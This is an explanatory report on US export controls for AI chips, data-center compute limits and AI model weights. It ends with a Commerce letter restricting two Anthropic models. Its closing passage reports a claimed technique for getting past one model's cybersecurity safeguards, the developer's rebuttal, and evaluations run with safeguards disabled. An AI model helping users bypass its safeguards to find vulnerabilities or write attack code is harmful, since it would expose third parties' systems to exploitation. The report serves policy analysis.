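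Beijing restricted H200 imports, although both sides had assumed that China would buy as many chips as the United States allowed. Tom's Hardware relays earlier reports that Chinese regulators were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese chips. The restrictions are a serious problem for Trump's argument, because if Beijing lets companies import H200s only to cover what Chinese manufacturers can't supply, the sales won't take much business from those manufacturers. They would add to China's computing power without slowing its chip industry. The restrictions also kept McGuire's larger estimate from being tested, since a tripling would have required far more chips than seem to have arrived.

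### The records released in November 2026

Two senior Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, asked Commerce on December 22, 2025, to disclose the H200 applications and any approvals. License records are confidential under ECRA, and the public saw none for the next eleven months.

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the export license records himself. Mast had also sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would make the administration notify Congress before such exports. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. The exact number was 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs from December 2025 to May 2026. If all of them had been H200s,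 their total TPP would have equaled that of about 5.9 million H20s, over four times the H20 orders that alarmed officials in 2025.

The committee called this the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history, which seems right, since the 2026 records list buyers and numbers of chips. The best-known earlier release, also from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, in October 2021, showed that between November 2020 and April 2021 BIS had approved 113 licenses worth about $61 billion for suppliers of Huawei, and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for suppliers of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Those totals showed how much trade BIS was permitting with two companies on a US restricted list, but not whether the sellers were shipping advanced processors or ordinary parts.

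#### Who could buy

The table combines the approvals reported in *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, with those listed by seller in Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| DiDi | 99,780 |
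| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| Li Auto | 8,260 |
| Great Wall Motor | 4,800 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| Other buyers | 345,028 |

Six of the approvals were for exactly 75,000 chips each. Nvidia could sell that many to each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could sell that many to each of ByteDance, Tencent and DiDi, a ride-hailing company. Together these approvals make up just over half of the total. Companies with such different businesses are unlikely to have needed the same number of chips, so officials probably applied a ceiling to each pairing of buyer and seller. Nvidia's statement that the approvals came with "limited volumes" fits this. If there was such a ceiling, it restricted the largest buyers more directly than anything in the published rule, and the public learned of it only because a committee chair released the records.

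An outsider could also use the records of AMD's three approvals, which together cover 225,000 chips, to test the rule. To export all of those chips within the 50 percent limit, AMD would need to have shipped at least 450,000 MI325Xs to customers in the United States. BIS has the actual number shipped from AMD's application. Anyone with that number could tell whether the volume limit still had any effect after the approvals.

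#### What BIS did with the applications

The records cover 54 applications, which is close to the pace of 100 a year that BIS had predicted. BIS approved 21, rejected one, returned nine without action and still had 23 under review.

The approval rate depends heavily on what is counted. BIS approved 39 percent of the applications and about a quarter of the chips, but it approved 21 of the 22 applications on which it made a final decision. An official who wanted to sound strict could cite the share of chips, and a critic could cite the share of final decisions. After the 2022 rule, a commenter rightly asked BIS to include pending and returned applications in any licensing data, since excluding them here makes the approval rate much higher.

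The returned applications included all five that Nvidia filed for ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud businesses in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, for more than 1.1 million chips. This outcome fits the January rule, which kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers abroad. By returning the applications instead of formally denying them, BIS kept the chips out of those data centers without having to give Nvidia reasons for a denial.

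#### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

Mast pointed to approvals for companies that the Defense Department lists as Chinese military companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that only Tencent, listed since January 2025, was formally on the list when Commerce approved the licenses. The Defense Department added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, withdrew that version of the list, and included them again in June, after the approvals.

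Being on this list doesn't bar a company from receiving exports. The January rule excludes "military end users", which the EAR define separately. Both decisions about Tencent could therefore be lawful, even though one department called it a military company and another approved 150,000 advanced chips for it. There may be a good explanation, such as conditions on where Tencent could use the chips, but the public information about the licenses doesn't include one.

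McGuire said the approvals raise doubts about whether Commerce "conducted any serious national security review", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Nvidia answered that the process took more than half a year and that the approvals had strict conditions. Neither claim establishes whether the review was serious, since a long review can still be a poor one. Judging that would require the recommendations of the Defense, State and Energy departments and the reasons for the final decision.

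The committee also accused Nvidia of asking to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales. The committee's press release doesn't name the alleged fronts. Nvidia and AMD both said they comply with export controls.

Under ECRA, the full committee decides whether to disclose such records, but the press release cites Mast's own authority as chairman and doesn't mention a committee determination. Whether or not the committee made one, the public got these records because Mast chose to release them, six months after the last approval they cover.

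### Approved, shipped and delivered

An export license permits a sale but doesn't require one. The license records marked the approved orders as not shipped, though news reports that the United States had "approved exports" of nearly 900,000 chips could easily give the impression that China had received them.

| Date | Evidence on shipments |
|---|---|
| May 11, 2026 | License records show no approved chips shipped |
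| July 14 | Kessler tells Congress of "very few shipments" |
| Quarter to October 25 | Nvidia sells $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China |
| November | Reuters reports about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong |
| November 17 | Nvidia says that it has stopped shipping them |

Kessler confirmed at the July hearing that Chinese companies had bought some H200s, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. He compared the shipments with the number of licenses but gave no figure for either. The records support his account, since nothing had shipped two months earlier. But his description was soon out of date, and by October it left out a quarter in which Nvidia's sales reached $2.4 billion.

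Nvidia disclosed that number in a report to its investors, as it had the cost of the H20 restriction. The total covers the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, the H100 and the H20, and Nvidia didn't say how much came from each. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts the total at about 2 percent of the company's revenue for the quarter. In the previous quarter, shipments to China were less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

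The Hong Kong figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Even at $12,000 each, the price reported for the much weaker H20, $2.4 billion would pay for only 200,000 chips. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or perhaps the reported figure was too high. If the figure is right, the chips were close to everything Nvidia had permission to sell as of May, because at least 225,000 of the 879,868 approvals belonged to AMD. BIS may also have granted more licenses over the summer, a period the records don't cover.

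Hong Kong also makes it unclear what counts as a delivery. The EAR have treated it as part of China since December 2020, so BIS considers a chip that arrives there to have been exported to China, but the chip still needs permission from the Chinese authorities to enter the mainland. Reports of large exports and of small deliveries could therefore both be true. Reuters reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, a small fraction of the 75,000 that Nvidia could sell to each of the largest.

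Nvidia gave no reason for the halt, didn't say whether it was permanent, and left further sales out of its forecast. Beijing's restrictions are enough to explain the decision. BIS had not withdrawn the January policy. As with the H20, a decision by the buyer's government or the seller did more to stop the chips than the published threshold did.

### What the 2025 reporting law leaves out

Congress had already tried to make disclosure more routine with an August 2025 law requiring annual reports. The first report was due within a year, but Mast's press release doesn't mention one and relies on the older powers in ECRA.

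Commerce could follow the law exactly without telling Congress about the 21 H200 approvals. The law's annual report covers licenses involving companies on two Commerce lists, the Entity List and the list of military end users. The January rule requires sellers to certify that their transactions don't involve companies on the Entity List or military end users, so the report doesn't have to include licenses that meet the rule's conditions. Tencent and Alibaba are on the Pentagon's list, but that list doesn't count for this purpose.

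## Limits on total computing power: the 2025 quotas and the 2026 remote-access rule

A limit on each chip does not limit how many chips a buyer can collect. The 1.33 million H20s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered in 2025 were all below the 2023 limits, but their combined TPP would have been about 3.1 billion, equal to that of 199,000 H100s. Chinese companies could also get around the limit by renting. A company that could not import an H100 could pay a data center in Malaysia for time on one, and on paper the chip had been sold to a Malaysian owner. National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips in these years. Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China, while others stayed in place and served Chinese customers remotely.

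BIS has twice tried to limit total computing power rather than the performance of each chip. It added up TPP by customer and by country in 2025, and by data center in 2026. Such limits are harder for outsiders to check than a per-chip limit, because only the seller, the data center operator and its tenants know how many chips are running and for whom.

### The quotas of January 2025

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement depending on the destination. It also added a control on the weights of some AI models.

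| Destination | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No license needed, under an exception |
| Most other countries | License, with a presumption of approval up to a cap for each country |
| China and other arms-embargoed countries, and Macau | License, with a presumption of denial |

The country cap was 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s, according to accounts from the time. Poland and Switzerland were not among the 18 countries exempt from the caps, so they had caps too. The concern was that chips could move from an open country to a restricted one. BIS therefore looked at the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power and the security the recipient promised, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

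Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception for small buyers. Each customer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, an amount BIS considered too small to be a significant security risk. According to JD Supra, the customer had to certify that it met the exception's terms and tell BIS when it reached the yearly maximum. BIS also had to receive notice before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP (203 H100s) or more.

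Officials probably arrived at the figure of 26.9 million by choosing a number of chips and converting it to TPP. The White House described the allowance as "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs", and 1,700 H100s have a combined TPP of 26,900,800 if each chip's speed is rounded down to 989 trillion operations a second. That doesn't explain why officials considered 1,700 chips safe but not 3,000. The allowance also renewed each January, so it limited how fast a small buyer could grow but not its eventual size. A customer could have built up about 5,100 H100s in three years.

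Large data-center companies could apply for validated end user status, under which BIS vets a company once instead of reviewing each order. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could get a universal authorization to build almost anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one other country, so it would have needed at least four other countries to use the remaining 25 percent in full. BIS measured the 75 percent share in aggregate TPP, so a company could not meet the requirement by keeping many old chips at home and sending a few fast ones abroad. Companies from other countries, except the arms-embargoed ones, could apply for a national authorization covering specified sites up to a specified size.

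### Eighteen months without enforcement

Nvidia was the most prominent AI company to speak out against the rule, according to Kharon, a research firm. On the day BIS released the rule, Nvidia said that officials had drafted it in secret, that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, and that it would control technology already found in gaming computers. The complaint about secrecy was fair, because BIS had not published a proposal first. But companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, and BIS accepted comments until the same day, so they had four months to argue for changes.

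Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and that it promised a formal rescission notice and, "in the future", a replacement. The notice and the replacement appeared together in November 2026.

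The Diffusion Rule had replaced an older license requirement for particular groups of countries with a worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, companies could not tell from the published regulations how much of the old requirement still applied. BIS answered part of that question more than a year later, on May 31, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance, which confirmed that the 2023 requirement still covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they were.

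### The limit of 12 million

The replacement rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can use, regardless of who owns the chips. An exporter needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center outside the United States that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of the 22 arms-embargoed countries. No license exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

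The limit also covers chips that are already abroad. Suppose a data center in Thailand imports 2,000 H100s for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The chips have not moved, but BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, so the data center needs a license. WilmerHale notes that this applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including data centers run by American companies.

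National Law Review converted the limit into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a small amount of computing power for a data center. The 758 H100s would fill 95 servers and draw about 1 megawatt, while BIS had told exporters in May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had an aggregate TPP of 32.4 million, 2.7 times the limit.

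However, TPP counts operations per second, so the limit restricts how fast a company can train a model but not how much training it can eventually do. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, which takes roughly two months on 2,048 chips. On 757 H100s, just below the limit, the same work would take about five months. That delay would put a company at a disadvantage if it were trying to keep up with competitors, but a company willing to wait could still train the model.

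WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", since the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance was more than twice as large. The comparison is useful for scale, but the 2025 allowance covered what one customer could import in a year, while the 2026 limit covers what Chinese companies can use at one time.

#### Why 12 million?

BIS linked the rule to three dangers, which Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists as faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and shifts in the military balance. These are reasons to limit access to computing power, but they do not explain why the limit is 12 million rather than 6 million or 30 million. Neither WilmerHale's nor Greenberg Traurig's account of the threshold includes an explanation of the figure from BIS. BIS also did not translate the limit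 into hardware, so National Law Review had to do its own conversion.

This limit is harder to explain than the earlier ones because, unlike the 2025 allowance, it doesn't correspond to a round number of H100s. Three GB300 racks have an aggregate TPP of 11,664,000, just under the limit. Officials may have meant to allow three of Nvidia's newest racks and no more, or they may equally have picked a round TPP figure.

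#### What counts toward the total

Law firms disagree on whose use counts toward the limit. WilmerHale describes a limit on the total for all the covered companies that a data center serves, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a limit on each company's access. A data center with ten unrelated Chinese tenants, each using 100 H100s, would provide 15.8 million TPP in total. It would need a license under WilmerHale's reading but not Katten's.

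A provider can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together if their networks let them share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A digital link is enough. A Chinese company could still rent 757 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. This arrangement would be awkward for training one large model, but it would work well for running a finished one because each site can serve its own users.

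The rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company can therefore rent as many of those chips as the provider will offer without reaching this limit. This makes some sense, because American authorities can inspect a data center in Virginia much more easily than one in Johor. But BIS's stated concern is what Chinese companies do with the computing power, and that doesn't depend on where the chips are.

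Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter selling chips to a data center must obtain information about the center's checks on its customers, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control those customers. If the data center can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. The rule also covers indirect access, such as a Singaporean customer that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. All the evidence for these checks is in private contracts and customer files, which BIS can request but the public can't.

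#### Recommender systems and "super intelligence"

Computing power that a data center provides only for a "commercial recommender system" is exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems choose which products or videos to show a user, and BIS considers them a smaller threat. The exemption excludes any system that generates new text, images, software or other content, even if it also makes recommendations. But a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, and the exporter's report doesn't show how the chip is used later, so someone would have to inspect the data center's records to find out.

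The exemption defines a recommender system as a kind of "SI tool". SI stands for "super intelligence", which this rule uses where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence". Superintelligence ordinarily means an AI far more capable than any human, which doesn't describe a recommender system. The new wording doesn't change which chips are controlled, since Greenberg Traurig confirms that the technical limits in the control list stayed the same. But it makes the rules harder to compare, because a search for the same phrase in the 2025 and 2026 texts would miss provisions on the same subject.

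### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

The rule separately requires a license for any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever its use. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Reviewers consider how effective a country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also restores the earlier license requirement for three existing groups of countries. The United Arab Emirates has separate terms, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

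This approach is narrower than that of the 2025 Diffusion Rule. Poland and Switzerland no longer have a cap, and the new requirement applies to countries that officials suspect. But under the Diffusion Rule, a middle-tier country knew how many chips it could expect, while a Malaysian buyer now depends on case-by-case decisions with no published quantity.

Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license, so an American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia. Its suppliers must send BIS monthly reports that identify each party, product, TPP, quantity and date. BIS could use these reports to calculate how much computing power American companies are adding in each of the five countries. It could publish the totals by country without naming any customer, which would let outsiders see how much of the trade the exemption covers.

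### What the 2023 words covered

In the rule's preamble, BIS wrote that the October 2023 control on exports "for an entity" headquartered in China also covers shipments on the Chinese company's behalf, and "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments to the company itself. BIS gave two examples, one in which the Chinese company is the purchaser and one in which it remotely uses more than 50 percent of a data center's computing power.

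The second example creates another threshold, which can lead to a different result from the limit of 12 million:

| Data center | Rented to one Chinese company | Share | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s | 300 (4.7 million TPP) | 60% | No | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 (15.8 million TPP) | 10% | Yes | No |

BIS says the exporter that supplied the smaller data center for this purpose has needed a license since 2023, and it tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The larger data center falls under the new control, which allows 90 days to get a license to continue, even though it provides the Chinese company with more than three times as much computing power as the smaller one.

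BIS has a reasonable argument for part of its reading. A chip that a Chinese company pays for and has delivered to a warehouse in Singapore is plainly "for" that company. BIS can also reconcile this reading with its earlier advice that selling computing power is not subject to the EAR, because that advice was about the service, while the 2023 control is about shipping the chips used to provide it.

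The part about renting is much less convincing. The 2023 phrase contains no percentage, so even a careful reader could not have known that 51 percent was forbidden and 49 percent allowed. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to cloud computing but that Congress has not passed. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. A defender could answer that the bill was meant to cover remote access more broadly, including cases where nobody exports a chip.

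The press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also fits poorly with the agency's claim. BIS wrote that the rule was "further aligning" protections on remote access with "existing controls on the physical shipment" of technology, which suggests that the existing controls mainly covered shipments. After reading the rule, lawyers still described the earlier position as open. A&O Shearman writes in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) that Chinese companies "have been able to remotely access" these chips through rented capacity abroad, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney write that the old rules "arguably did not prevent" it.

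On this evidence, BIS probably changed the limit in 2026, at least for renting. The question may not reach a court soon, because ECRA rules out the usual lawsuit against a regulation. The most likely test is a case in which BIS penalizes a company that refuses to settle. Companies that report themselves would accept BIS's reading before any judge has considered it.

### Authorship and comments

The press release credits Treasury and the National Security Council with the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions neither in the rule's summary, writing that "the Department of Commerce is establishing new rules". The press release doesn't by itself make the rule invalid, because agencies often draft rules together and a White House can direct a department's work. But agencies rarely announce that others wrote their regulations, so WilmerHale's inference of a split is plausible.

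Who wrote the rule matters to outsiders mainly because it determines who knows why the limit is 12 million. BIS receives the public comments and answers questions about the rule, but says it did not write it. A 1996 appeals court ruling held that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the National Security Council. The act does cover Treasury, but agencies can usually withhold drafts and internal advice. The council also declined to explain the 2002 supercomputer limit to GAO.

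Public comments could help expose a poorly chosen number, but BIS asked for them only after the limit had taken effect. The risk of stockpiling justified acting quickly on new shipments. It is a weaker reason to rush a limit on chips already abroad, where BIS gave data centers 90 days anyway.

The comment period ends on January 18, 2027, or on January 19 if the deadline moves because the 18th is a federal holiday. Data centers already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies need a license by February 17 to continue. BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, but WilmerHale thinks it probably means more than 12 million TPP. A data center that asks BIS in a comment to clarify the word may have to apply for its license before it gets an answer.

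## Controls on AI models: the 10^26 threshold and the letter that named two models

Limits on chips and data centers restrict who can train or run an advanced AI model, but not where a finished model can be sent. The US government has tried to control finished models twice. In January 2025 BIS published a limit based on the amount of computation used to train a model, but never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a private letter to Anthropic, an American AI developer, that restricted two of its models by name. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

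### What entry 4E091 covered

The Diffusion Rule, best known for its chip quotas, also created ECCN 4E091 to control model weights. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer's permission, and can more easily remove its safeguards. BIS was also worried that a thief could copy weights instantly, so a single leak might be permanent.

The entry covered the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Exporting them to any country required a license. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allied countries could use a license exception if they met security conditions, but not for sites in Macau, China or other arms-embargoed countries. Most other buyers faced a presumption of denial. The entry also applied to weights produced abroad if the developer had trained the model on controlled chips.

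BIS allowed foreign employees of American and allied companies to work with the weights without a license. It also allowed customers anywhere to keep using the models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Commerce restricted both kinds of access in June 2026.

BIS explained the 10^26 threshold better than most of its chip limits. It wrote that a control on models below 10^26 operations would be ineffective because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It also wrote that government experts expected models above the threshold to "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security. These two reasons resemble the lower and upper bounds of the 1995 supercomputer study, but BIS published no test results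 to support the second. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already used 10^26 operations as the level at which developers had to report to the government.

### Open models and the moving limit

The entry did not cover published weights. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and noted that no open model was known to have reached 10^26 operations.

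It would make little sense to guard a closed model that is weaker than one anybody can download, so the entry also had a provision that raised the limit as open models improved. It worked in three steps:

1. Find the most capable open model, using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.
2. Estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
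3. Exempt every closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

If matching the best open model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no license, even though it is over the original limit. BIS added that the estimated number of operations should not fall when training methods improve, so that an exempt model would not become controlled again.

This design was unusually good because it tied the limit to something outsiders could observe. But the second step was difficult, because it required estimating the cost of a training run that might never happen. Exporters could rely on guidance from BIS, or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department if they published any. They could also ask BIS for a ruling on their own model, which would be confidential under ECRA.

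A company can also take an open model, train it further and keep the result private. The entry exempted such a model unless the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a larger total, whichever was higher. The preamble to the rule gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry's figure is probably the intended one because it is exactly a quarter of 10^26.

The entry was less clear about what the 25 percent was a share of. It referred to the operations "defined in Note 2", but it had two notes with that number. One defined training operations in general, and the other set out the moving limit. A developer adding a lot of training to a very large open model could have reached different answers depending on which note it used.

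### Estimating training compute

BIS explained how to count operations with a simple network of N weights. For each piece of training data, the network first makes a prediction, which takes N multiply-accumulates, or 2N operations. It then works backward to find how each weight should change, which takes twice as many. The total is 6N for each piece of data. For a language model trained on D tokens:

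training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

For example, Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's own figure and is 38 percent of the 10^26 limit.

Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those count toward N. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours, enough for about 10^25 operations at the chips' peak 16-bit speed. The formula's result is about a third of that, which is plausible because chips in a training cluster never run at peak speed all the time.

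| Model | Training operations | Share of 10^26 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% | Published weights and tokens |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10^25 | 20% | Outside estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | Published weights and tokens |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10^26 | 500% | Outside estimate |

The two outside estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. They are much less certain than the others because OpenAI and xAI did not publish the numbers used in the formula.

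Estimates of the computation used to train a model can differ enough to fall on either side of the 10^26 limit. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, as having 2.8 trillion parameters. If it used all of them for every token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, training took 2.5 × 10^26 operations. If it used 100 billion per token, training took 9 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the limit.

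The hardware method also shows how this limit compares with the data-center rule of November 2026. At 40 percent of peak speed, an H100 would need about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. A company renting 757 H100s, the most that fit under the 12 million TPP threshold, would need more than ten years, while one with 100,000 could finish in a month.

### What training compute misses

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. For models of the same design, more training compute generally produces better performance. Developers also set a compute budget before they start training, so they can tell in advance whether a model will need a license. Under a limit based on test results, they wouldn't know until the model was finished.

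The relationship between training compute and performance weakens when training methods change. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate continued, a developer in November 2026 could match a January 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 1.5 × 10^25, which would have been far below the limit for closed models.

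Training compute can also be a poor guide to which of two leading models is more capable. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a less capable model that it released earlier in 2025.

#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, which gives the smaller model some of the larger one's abilities at much lower cost. BIS anticipated this and required a developer to count the operations that generated the training data toward the threshold if more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by another model. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations that trained that model too.

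For example, a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train. If a closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations generated 11 percent of the training data, the smaller model's total would rise to about 1.3 × 10^26, and it would need a license. If the share were 9 percent, the total would stay at 6.3 × 10^24, even though the smaller model would be almost the same.

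The provision would also have been hard to comply with for a company that bought the data or generated it through another developer's API. The company would have needed to know the larger model's training compute, which that model's developer might never have published.

#### Compute used after training

The count included fine-tuning but not the operations a model performs when customers use it. Developers can now get better answers from a model by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to its training total. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because the entry counted "all steps" of training but excluded the collection of training data, and generating the model's own attempts at a task could be described as either.

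#### Who can check the figure

Anyone with a data sheet can calculate a chip's TPP, but there is no equivalent document for calculating a closed model's training compute. The developer has the training records, and a cloud company that rented out the chips knows how many it supplied and for how long, but outsiders have to estimate the total. Biden's executive order would have given the government figures from the largest developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, a week after BIS released the Diffusion Rule.

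A license threshold could instead be based on tests of what a model can do. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a test on 41 recent software vulnerabilities, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results show what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. Someone would have to repeat such tests as models and attacks changed.

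These weaknesses never affected a license decision, because BIS never enforced the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS removed it along with the provision on weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

The entry was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Commerce did not use it. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model, and Fable 5 was a version with safeguards that blocked cybersecurity tasks. According to Cyber Security News, both launched on June 9. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

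The letter told Anthropic to apply for a license before any export, reexport or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report whose writers had seen a copy. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and had no end date.

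The letter also covered foreign persons inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Under the EAR, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. The company said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

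#### The reported reason

Accounts of the letter differ on whether it gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report, also based on a copy of the letter, that the concern was use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The two reports are compatible if the letter named this legal ground without supporting facts. Anthropic also said that the letter contained no specific details.

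The trigger for the letter is known only at second hand. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards. The company reportedly said this would let a user find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attack code.

Anthropic described something much less serious in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It added that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and that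 no tester had found a method that broadly bypassed them.

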